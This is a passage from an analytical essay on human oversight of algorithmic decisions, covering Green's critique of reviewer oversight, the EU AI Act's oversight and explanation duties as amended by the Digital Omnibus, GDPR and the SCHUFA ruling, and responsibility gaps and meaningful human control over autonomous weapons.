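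Green's article also cites some evidence in the same direction, an evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which Allegheny staff overrode many of their tool's errors. Child-welfare workers may have an advantage over judges because they have information about the family that the score leaves out, and in the trial they also had to discuss the case with colleagues. Both conditions make the result hard to generalize. Grimon and Mills describe a similar evaluation at another agency that found some change in investigation rates but was too small to detect any effect on children.

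Still, the general claim that people can't usefully review algorithms no longer fits the evidence. Green allowed for this possibility when he called the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question, and he objects to laws that treat the question as settled.

### How a safeguard becomes an excuse

Green's second criticism is that if an agency's reviewers fail, the requirement to have them does harm of its own. The requirement reassures people about a tool that the agency shouldn't be using, and it shifts blame from those who chose the tool to those who operate it.

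He illustrates the false reassurance with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on whether judges could consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court worried that the score might be inaccurate or biased and that relying on it might violate due process. It still allowed judges to consider COMPAS, provided they used their discretion and received a written list of concerns with the score. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

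Green thinks this reasoning is self-defeating. If the judge isn't allowed to change a sentence because of the score, there is no point in showing it to the judge. If the judge is, the court needed to decide whether the score was good enough for that use, and couldn't leave the question to the judge's discretion. The court could perhaps answer that a score may confirm a decision and give a judge more confidence in it, but that confidence is worth having only if the score is accurate, which the court doubted.

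The clearest example of this shift of blame is in Detroit, where police made the first known US arrest caused by a faulty facial recognition match. According to Green, the match was clearly wrong. The investigators could have noticed and stopped the arrest, so this was a failure of human oversight in the ordinary sense. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The police chief went on national television and blamed sloppy investigative work, and the three companies behind the technology blamed the people who used it.

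The police chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department used it almost exclusively on Black suspects. Green argues that the chief and the vendors bore more responsibility than the officers who made the arrest. The officers only partly fit the description of a moral crumple zone, since they could have compared the two faces. But a department that gives its staff a tool with that error rate is relying on them to reject nearly all of its results, and it should have to explain why it expected them to be able to do so.

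Green adds that even perfect reviewers would make unjust systems easier to defend. If Detroit's officers caught every false match, critics would find it harder to argue that the police shouldn't be scanning faces at all. Green may be right about the politics, but that isn't a reason to want worse reviewers, because catching false matches keeps innocent people out of jail whether or not the police should be scanning faces.

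### Institutional oversight, applied to Allegheny

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to publicly justify an algorithm, and any human review of it, before using it for high-stakes decisions. He doesn't take the Allegheny tool through the whole procedure, but his article has enough detail to show how that would work.

The agency first asks whether the decision should involve an algorithm at all. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm becomes, and Green's examples are police use of facial recognition and predictive policing. Child-welfare scores aren't among his examples, though some critics might add them. For other uses, the answer depends on how much the decision needs individual judgment and how trustworthy tests have shown the algorithm to be.

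| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only humans decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | Only humans decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only humans decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

Deciding whether to investigate a family takes a lot of discretion, so the Allegheny tool belongs in the right-hand column. Its row is harder to settle. The county would have to publish the code, the training data and tests of accuracy and fairness. It would also have to defend its choice to predict removal from home within two years, a stand-in for maltreatment that depends partly on the agency's own past decisions. If the county couldn't defend that choice, the staff would have to work without the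 score.

If the county could, it would next need evidence that its staff make better decisions with the tool. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments with laypeople to find out where people go wrong, then running experiments with practitioners. The county would also need a plan to monitor how staff use the tool after adoption, for instance by checking whether they override the score more often for families of one race.

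Then the county would publish its report and submit it for approval. Green's model for local government is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A city department there must report to the council on any surveillance technology it wants. The council discusses the report in a public meeting, and the department can't proceed if the council says no. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, as they already do with new regulations.

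Grimon and Mills's work raises a problem for this sequence. They doubt that findings from online experiments or old case files apply to complicated social services, and their own positive result came from real teams handling real reports. If a county had to prove the benefit in a laboratory first, it might never have reached that trial. Some states have held off using such tools because of worries about bias, and if the 21 percent figure holds elsewhere, that caution has left some children worse off. Green could address this problem by letting a council approve a limited trial and then requiring a second vote on the results.

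Although Green calls his scheme oversight, much of it is accountability. He moves oversight from the caseworker at the moment of the prediction to the agency's leaders and an elected body in the months before adoption. The agency has to explain itself to the elected body, which can question it and refuse permission. This matches Bovens's definition of accountability fairly closely, except that the agency is explaining a plan instead of past conduct. Green also expects the scheme to lead people to ask, after something goes wrong, whether the agency should have adopted the algorithm. Leaders who had no evidence that staff could oversee it would not be allowed to blame the staff. Reviewers would still answer for their own work, but would be judged less harshly if they never had a fair chance of doing it.

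### Can the reviewer be made effective?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that critics and supporters have been arguing about whether oversight works without saying what would make it work. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can really change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that is out of order doesn't count.
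- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a remedy.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a mind-numbing job can prevent.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions may meet the other three conditions and make things worse.

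On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. A reviewer who fails for lack of causal power, knowledge or self-control is therefore not morally responsible for the failure.

A judge reading a risk score has the power to ignore it and usually means well, but lacks epistemic access, because a single prediction gives few signs that it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues suggest having reviewers reach their own view before they see the output, since reviewers who see a high score tend to notice whatever supports it. Green also lists this approach as promising.

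They are less confident about requiring reviewers to justify each override. Having to explain a decision may encourage care, but someone who must file a report whenever they disagree with the system may accept a bad output to avoid the report. Green mentions that Allegheny has required a written reason and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Asking staff for reasons when they agree with the score as well would remove the imbalance, though it would take some time.

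The four conditions come from philosophical analysis, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each is enough. They also accept that the evidence on oversight is mixed. Their main objection to Green is that he would demote human oversight too quickly, but the two positions complement each other well. Green wants an agency to test whether its reviewers can do the job, and the agency could use the four conditions to decide what to test.

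### Designing for distrust

Another reply accepts that reviewers are fallible and builds the institution around that fact. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust by institutionalising distrust. People can afford to trust officials because elections, courts and divided powers protect them if the officials turn out badly. Applied to the oversight of AI, the idea assumes that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and it leads to six principles:

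- Justification: an institution gives evidence that its overseers can do what it asks of them.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they don't start pleasing a client in the hope of more work.
- Collective decisions: several people decide, so that one person's bias or bad motive counts for less.
- Limited competence of institutions: no oversight body acquires too much authority, and others can check it.
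- Justiciability and accountability: people whom a decision harms can appeal or go to court.
- Transparency: the public can find out whether a human is really involved and how well that person performs.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who rotates out after two years takes their experience with them, and a group can amplify its members' errors instead of cancelling them. The child-protection trial gives some support for collective decisions, since the tool improved equity more in larger teams. But the county didn't assign workers to teams at random, so something else about those teams may explain the difference.

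Justification also has a limit, which Green's scheme shares. An agency can count injuries, but it can't measure whether reviewers make decisions fairer until someone defines fairness. That choice of definition can be hard to see in a report full of figures.

The most practical objection to institutional oversight is that agencies will turn it into paperwork. An agency that wants a tool will hire consultants to write the justification, choose tests it expects to pass and send the council a long document shortly before the meeting. Councillors have little time or expertise to assess it. They may well rubber-stamp the report because checking it is hard, just as a caseworker may rubber-stamp a score. The council's approval would then protect the agency from blame even more than a caseworker's would. Green concedes that getting the public to take part in such decisions remains an open challenge.

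His partial answer is that his scheme puts the burden of proof on the agency. Without the evidence, the agency can't use the algorithm, whereas most current policies allow it as long as a human is present. Documenting oversight can also expose unnoticed problems. When Gaube and colleagues used their documentation template on a hiring system, they found that it had two official overseers and a risk that neither would feel responsible. But they were looking for faults, and an agency seeking approval has an incentive not to find any, so a council would do better to have someone independent run the tests.

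Even an honest review gives no remedy to a person the algorithm later harms. If Detroit's council had examined facial recognition and rejected it, the man would probably not have been arrested over a false match. If the council had approved it, Green's procedure would have given him a public record of who made that decision and why, but he would still have needed a right to sue the department to get compensation.

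## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

Green would use a single public review for tasks that European law divides among several statutes. The AI Act requires that someone be able to watch a high-risk system and stop it. Data protection law partly determines whether a person harmed by the system gets an explanation, and laws other than these two mostly determine whether she is compensated.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to estimate how likely loan applicants are to repay. The system gives one applicant a low score, a loan officer looks at the score, and the bank turns her down. Assessing creditworthiness is one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, as is ranking job applicants. The software firm that sells the system is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and each has its own oversight duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed these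 duties until December 2027.

### What the provider must build

Article 14 is mainly about design, so the provider is responsible for most of it. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the current text in five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed, with suitable interfaces, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

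The Act requires human oversight in order to reduce harm, the plainest of the reasons for oversight that Goldenfein finds in the literature. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance* that earlier EU policy documents tied oversight to human autonomy. The Act doesn't list autonomy among its aims for oversight.

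Paragraph 3 allows two kinds of measure. The provider can build a safeguard into the system, such as a screen that hides the score until the loan officer has recorded his own view. Or it can specify a safeguard for the bank to put in place, such as a second reader for every refusal. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| The overseer must be able to | At the bank |
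|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it predicts badly for people with short credit histories, and notice if refusals suddenly rise |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that he may be accepting scores too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what risk of default a given score stands for |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve the loan despite the score |
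| Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Switch it off and go back to assessing applications by hand |

These are all abilities, and the provider complies by making it possible to exercise them. If the loan officer could override any score but never does, the provider hasn't necessarily breached Article 14.

The requirement about automation bias looks especially weak, since even training didn't remove the bias in the research Green cites. The paragraph also mentions only relying too much on a system, not relying too little. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi add that the Act treats explanations of a system's output only as a help to overseers, although they can also lead people to trust a malfunctioning system.

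Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face on camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks are better than a countersignature, though both people start from the same match and may both be inclined to believe it.

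This rule seems designed for cases like the false arrest in Detroit, but it doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom. Article 26 keeps some protection for suspects by barring police who search recorded footage from making decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

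### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank can decide how to organise its own staff and resources for this oversight.

These words cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think an effective overseer needs. Authority gives the loan officer causal power, while competence and training help him know when something is wrong. Support could include reasonable shifts, which would help with self-control. Neither article mentions his intentions or the time he needs. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi think the Act could have required sufficient time without fixing a number of minutes. The finance company that gave its reviewer 96 seconds for each proposal might satisfy a literal reading of Article 26. A regulator could reply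 that a reviewer with no time to think doesn't have the necessary support, but nobody has tested that argument.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi also complain that the Act neglects organisational measures and so risks putting a disproportionate burden on the individual overseer, "the last and weakest link". This is truer of Article 14 than of Article 26, which requires organisational measures to ensure that the bank follows the instructions. Their other complaint is harder to answer, because the provider chooses most of the oversight measures without knowing the bank's customers or staff, and the Act doesn't oblige the two companies to cooperate on oversight before the bank starts using the system.

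Article 26 makes the bank answerable to regulators. If the bank has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the public body that polices such products). It must report serious incidents immediately and cooperate with the authorities. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A bank that complies with the governance rules of financial services law is deemed to have met the general duty to monitor the system.

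### What nobody has to prove

Article 14 calls for effective oversight but gives no measure of effectiveness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the difficulty of setting clear standards for whether oversight is effective, whether overseers recognise their own automation bias and whether they understand a system well enough. It also describes why testing for compliance is likely to be complex.

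The provider does have to produce technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, so it must make a case that people can oversee the design. Neither article requires the bank to show that its loan officers catch bad scores. The bank could test this by inserting known errors into their work and counting how many they notice, but nothing in Article 26 requires it to. An organisational chart doesn't show that the person assigned to oversight can do the job, but according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies tend to offer one as evidence of human oversight and assume that this is enough.

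Official guidance may raise the standard. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has issued a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, and the European Commission must publish guidelines on applying both articles.

The applicant gets very little from either of them. Article 26 requires the bank to tell her that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about her. It doesn't require the bank to give her a reason, and she has no part in the reports that pass between the bank, the provider and the regulator.

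### Who answers to the applicant

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) focuses on accountability. Article 5(2) makes an organisation that controls personal data responsible for complying with principles such as fairness and accuracy, and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. A bank, for example, has this duty whether or not a loan officer oversees its lending decisions.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and gives people a right to human intervention when the law allows such a decision. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi explain that guidance from Europe's data protection authorities distinguishes review by someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision" from a token gesture. Article 22 still gives a bank, for example, an incentive to add an employee to the process, because a decision that the employee really makes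 isn't solely automated.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this way out in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from the agency. When she asked SCHUFA about its data on her, it gave her her score and a rough account of how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't owe her an explanation, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the agency had reached the score. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi take the judgment to mean that human involvement must be significant and capable of influencing the outcome.

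A loan officer who accepts every score therefore does little to exempt the bank from Article 22 of the GDPR. If the officer weighs each score carefully, the decision probably falls outside Article 22, so effective human oversight would remove the applicant's special protection against automated decisions.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of what she loses. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, she can require the bank to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the bank's decision. This right applies if the bank based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, even if a human made the decision. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc, a research programme, notes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR doesn't already give her a right to an explanation.

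BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right to an explanation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 doesn't itself let anyone reverse the refusal. In Bovens's terms, it gives her the account, but the judgment and consequences have to come from another forum.

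Breaches of Article 26, or of the provider's duties, can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, inspect a company's premises, question its staff and order it to explain its AI system, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can charge it up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on non-compliance, with the names of the parties.

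The AI Office is close to a complete forum under Bovens's definition, but it covers a limited group of companies. It mainly supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The bank would normally answer to a national authority. The applicant can complain to a regulator, but a fine doesn't compensate her. The AI Office's fines go into the EU budget.

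The GDPR lets people claim compensation for damage that results from a breach of its rules. For other damage, the applicant has to rely on liability law, which the AI Act doesn't directly regulate. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even if the victim can't prove negligence. A patient injured by a defective diagnostic system could rely on it whether or not a doctor was supposed to be checking the results. The loan applicant couldn't, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss.

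The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for someone like her to sue under national law. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. These faults included a provider's failure to design the system for effective oversight under Article 14 and a deployer's failure to use or monitor it according to the instructions. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

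### Three kinds of overseer

Goldenfein criticises empirical studies of oversight for trying to generalise from highly stylised experiments, and normative scholarship for praising human agency without looking at real examples of automation. In the three legal forms of oversight he distinguishes, the overseer must be a final decision-maker, a system operator or a supply-chain input. Each kind of overseer has a different relationship with the organisation that controls the technology, and so a different share of agency and liability. European law offers a plausible example of each form, though other readers might classify the provisions differently.

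- **Final decision-maker.** The loan officer whose judgment takes a refusal outside Article 22 is one. The decision is formally his, so he seems to have a lot of agency, and the bank can point to him when someone asks who decided.
- **System operator.** An employee in an electricity control room watches an AI system that balances supply and can bring it to a safe halt under Article 14. She doesn't make each decision. Her agency consists in the power to interrupt, and like the safety driver in Tempe she risks blame for whatever she fails to notice.
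- **Supply-chain input.** A firm sells hiring software with instructions that the employer must provide trained reviewers. The reviewers are then something the customer has to supply for the product to work as the law intends, rather like a compatible power source. Two companies settle the terms of their work, and after a failure each can blame the other.

Goldenfein argues more broadly that firms use the duty of oversight as a managerial instrument to balance legal compliance, efficiency and the distribution of liability. The bank could do this in good faith. Adding a loan officer may free it from Article 22, and giving him hundreds of files a day keeps the cost down. If a regulator complains, the bank can retrain or dismiss him. The provider has a similar choice under Article 14. It can pay to build a safeguard into the system or write it into the instructions for the bank to carry out.

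This helps explain why companies might welcome a duty whose benefits are uncertain, but it is a weaker reason for giving up the duty. Firms also handle liability strategically, for instance by settling a case before a jury can judge the design of their product, and few people conclude that liability has no value. A bank loses money when it rejects good customers, so it has some reason of its own to want a loan officer who catches errors. And after SCHUFA, a court can look past the officer's job title and ask what really determined the outcome.

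### One safeguard among several

The best defence of Article 14 is that it was meant to work alongside the Act's other requirements. The provider must also manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, build in logging, inform deployers about the system and make it accurate and robust. Article 14 gives particular attention to risks that persist despite these requirements. On this reading, the loan officer is a backstop for errors the other measures miss. Green's evidence that reviewers often fail would seriously undermine a law that relied on them alone, but it is a weaker objection to a law meant to remove most errors before the loan officer sees the score.

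The defence also includes a good reason for the vague wording. No single test of oversight would suit both a credit-scoring system and a surgical robot, and Article 14 adjusts the measures to a system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers must continue to monitor their systems after selling them. If the bank reports that its loan officers keep missing a certain kind of error, the provider can change the interface. Despite their criticisms, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi call human oversight a crucial component of AI governance.

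Serving as a backstop is difficult, however, because overseers have to catch the errors that every other safeguard missed. The safeguards also depend on one another. Suppose a provider assumes in its risk assessment that loan officers will correct half of the bad scores. The provider may then accept a less accurate system. If the loan officers correct hardly any, more applicants suffer than the provider predicted, and relying on human oversight has made the system worse. The provider could guard against this by testing the system with typical loan officers before selling it, and using the results in place of the assumption. Such evidence would fit naturally into risk management, but Articles 14 and 26 don't require it.

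The Omnibus has loosened parts of the system on which this defence relies. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but needn't guarantee any particular level of it. Legislators thought the stricter duty didn't suit every company and burdened small ones most. Article 26 still requires the bank's overseers to have "the necessary competence". The Commission can also no longer impose a standard template for monitoring systems after their sale, and will publish a voluntary one instead.

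The Commission can now limit requirements, including Article 14, for AI in some regulated products where product law already provides equivalent or higher protection. This could only remove duplication, depending on how carefully the Commission compares the two sets of rules, which it must do by August 2027.

### When the duties apply

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the burden on companies partly to delays in producing technical standards and setting up the national bodies needed to apply the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, explains that legislators separated the AI amendments from a larger package and hurried them through because the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August 2026. The amendments took effect six days earlier, with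 the following results.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for Annex III uses, such as lending and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 will probably have little effect before December 2027. The Omnibus didn't postpone it directly, but the right applies only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and the rules for that classification don't apply until then.

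Private companies can avoid these duties for longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, its provider and deployers are exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to the type and model, so one lawful sale before that date also covers units sold later. Many providers will lose the exemption because they update their software, but a provider that does not change the design could keep it indefinitely. A bank that buys an unchanged credit-scoring system in 2029 may therefore have no duty under Article 26 to assign anyone to oversee it.

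As the exemption is worded, the applicant that bank turns down would have no right to an explanation under Article 86 either. She would still have her rights under the GDPR. However, the larger package also contains proposals to amend it, which were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect.

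## Autonomous weapons: control as a condition of responsibility

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, but the demand for human control is at least as strong for those systems. Loan officers and safety drivers are needed mainly because they may prevent harm. Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons add that if nobody controls a weapon, it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for what it does. If they are right, control has to be in place beforehand, because an inquiry into a killing might otherwise find nobody who can fairly be blamed.

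An autonomous weapon is one that, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) list two other common objections to such weapons, neither of which depends on whether anyone can be blamed afterwards. One is that they will kill people whom the laws of war protect, because they can't reliably tell civilians from combatants. The other is that a machine shouldn't decide whether a person lives or dies, however accurate it is.

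### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm caused by an autonomous system for which no human seems to meet the conditions of responsibility. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the idea with examples such as a Mars rover and an office elevator. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). Their reasoning can be combined as follows:

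1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to bring about a different outcome.
2. An autonomous weapon can act in ways that neither its makers nor its users could predict or control.
3. So no human is responsible for some of the deaths it causes.
4. The weapon isn't responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. So nobody at all is responsible for those deaths.
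6. It is wrong to wage war with a weapon if nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
7. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons.

The moral conclusion is Sparrow's. Matthias considers it unrealistic to give up machines that learn, and expects the gap to widen.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a mountain road for two hours and destroy trucks carrying ammunition, but the drone destroys a truck full of children.

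The programmer has an excuse if the drone learned its behaviour. Matthias explains that an operating manual normally transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator is responsible for what the machine does within that specification, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. This division of responsibility no longer works if the manufacturer can't specify the behaviour. If a rover on Mars teaches itself which terrain is safe and then drives into a hole, its programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gained there. Sparrow adds that a weapon's programmer may have warned the army about the weapon's limits.

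The commander can say that she ordered an attack on ammunition, not on children. Sparrow accepts that commanders answer for ordinary weapons, such as shells, that go astray. But he thinks holding them responsible becomes less fair the more the weapon chooses its own targets. The drone can't suffer, so switching it off or scrapping it wouldn't punish it.

It is too quick to conclude that the commander is innocent because the drone is unpredictable. Even if she doesn't know which truck it will attack, she may well know that she can't predict it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for deciding to use an unpredictable system that then kills civilians. Matthias comes close to this point when he says that a company might be responsible for selling a learning elevator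 without advertising its dangers, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for what the elevator does on a particular day. That separation does little to excuse the commander, because she decided to launch the drone and the danger was that it would kill the wrong people.

The argument also applies best to machines that keep learning while in use. An army could turn off the drone's learning before launch and test the exact version that will fly. That would remove one source of surprise, though not all of them. As Matthias explains, people can test how a neural network behaves but can't simply read off what it has learned.

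What remains of the gap are the cases in which the commander didn't know about the danger and couldn't reasonably have been expected to.

### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is meant to prevent such cases. Campaigners and governments took up the phrase before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply one, starting from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. On that theory, people are responsible only if the process that leads to the action responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may see an excellent reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to do it. Their mind causes their behaviour, but they don't have the kind of control that responsibility requires.

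Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the process through which a human acts, and derive two conditions from this.

**Tracking** means that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons, or the facts that bear on them, changed. The commander has a reason to destroy ammunition and a much stronger reason not to kill children. The drone tracks her reasons if it would attack a truck loaded with ammunition but would hold its fire if the same truck were carrying children. It must do this reliably enough for the purpose, across the conditions it may meet.

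One successful mission is weak evidence of tracking. Suppose that most of the ammunition trucks in the drone's training images had canvas covers. The drone might pass many tests by detecting canvas, then attack a truck carrying children because it has a canvas cover too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a real image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most wolf photographs.

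Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that the condition applies to the whole arrangement of people and machines, so the drone itself doesn't have to understand why children matter. A person who watches the video and can call off the attack may supply that understanding. The army could also send the drone only to places where it won't encounter civilians.

**Tracing** requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

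Suppose the programmers know about the canvas problem but assume that the army will decide where the drone is safe to use. The commander knows that this decision is hers but thinks the drone can recognise ammunition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider this kind of case a responsibility gap, because nobody has both the technical knowledge and the awareness of being responsible. A good briefing before the launch could have closed the gap, even if nobody watched the flight.

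A commander may protest that she would not have launched an autonomous weapon if she had known it had a fatal flaw. That may excuse her, but it doesn't excuse programmers who knew of the flaw and kept quiet. If they did report it, but in a manual she wasn't trained to understand, the blame may lie with whoever sent her into the field unprepared. A careful investigation will often find someone at fault where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a gap in responsibility.

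They also suggest that a system may escape meaningful control if poorly trained commanders don't feel that its actions are their own. Taken alone, this would let commanders avoid responsibility by being indifferent. Their definition avoids the problem because it is enough that the commander was in a position to understand her responsibility, whether or not she felt it.

Meaningful human control doesn't make an attack lawful. Suppose the commander knows that the drone can't tell children from ammunition and launches it anyway to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as meaningful human control, because the drone's behavior matches her reasons, bad as they are, and she understands what she is doing. The two conditions ensure that someone can be blamed for the attack, but the laws of war are still needed to forbid it.

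### Control at machine speed

Scholars disagree about when the human has to decide. Peter Asaro and others require a human decision shortly before each attack. Mark Roorda thinks it can be enough for commanders to follow existing targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can come earlier, but doubt that current procedures are adequate. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could take it over. The general may be unable to assess all this even if a procedure requires her to.

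The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that meaningful control is possible at all. She argues that fast, AI-driven weapon systems leave the people working within them less and less room for moral judgment. Someone who has a few seconds to approve a shot at an incoming missile may press the button by reflex. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would agree that being in the loop doesn't by itself put this person in control.

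Defenders of setting limits in advance could reply that a warship's crew exercises control by deciding when to switch on its missile defences and what the system may shoot at. This is plausible on an empty sea but much less so in a town, where a school bus can arrive a minute after the planners have finished. Schwarz's objection may also apply to the planners, if an AI system proposes their targets and influences how they understand the battlefield. The automation bias that Green found among reviewers of government algorithms makes this a realistic worry. Setting limits in advance therefore answers Schwarz only where conditions stay close to what the planners expected.

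### Four gaps, and what control does for each

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has treated four different gaps as one problem. The drone strike could open all four at once.

| Gap | What is missing | After the strike | Would closer control of the drone help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who did wrong and has no excuse | Everyone involved can say that they couldn't have foreseen it | Often, because a person who could see the danger and stop the attack has fewer excuses |
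| Moral accountability | People who can explain their conduct to others | The commander can't tell the parents why the drone chose that truck | Partly, if the person in control also understands the drone |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain their conduct to a public forum | The ministry refers questions to a contractor, which keeps its software secret | Little, unless a forum can demand answers |
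| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Nobody asked what the drone had learned to look for | Partly, if control comes with training and a clear assignment of duties |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are more optimistic than the last column suggests. They think meaningful human control can help close all four gaps, but they use "control" broadly enough to include training, institutional design and keeping public officials able to explain what their organisations do. Much of what they call control is accountability. If control means only that a person watches the drone and can stop it, it helps most with the culpability gap. It doesn't require the ministry to release the video, and it doesn't give the parents anywhere to take their questions.

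Their broader notion does help identify who should answer. In the Tempe crash, they argue, the legal process treated the safety driver as the person in control because the car would have responded to her. But the car was also on that road because Uber wanted to test unfinished technology and Arizona wanted to attract technology companies. They conclude that both Uber and the state authorities bore some initial moral blame and owed an explanation to Herzberg's family and the public.

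### Does the gap exist, and does it matter?

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, arguing in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. In "Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps," Peter Königs challenges pessimists to say more clearly when gaps occur and why they are worrying.

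The drone strike lends some support to Königs's first challenge, since the gap shrank as more people's conduct was considered. An army can't close whatever gap remains by choosing someone to blame, however flexible its practices are. A commander who took every reasonable precaution did nothing wrong, and punishing her would make her a moral crumple zone. It is also easy to confuse a death for which nobody is responsible with one where investigators can't find out who is. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the single concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

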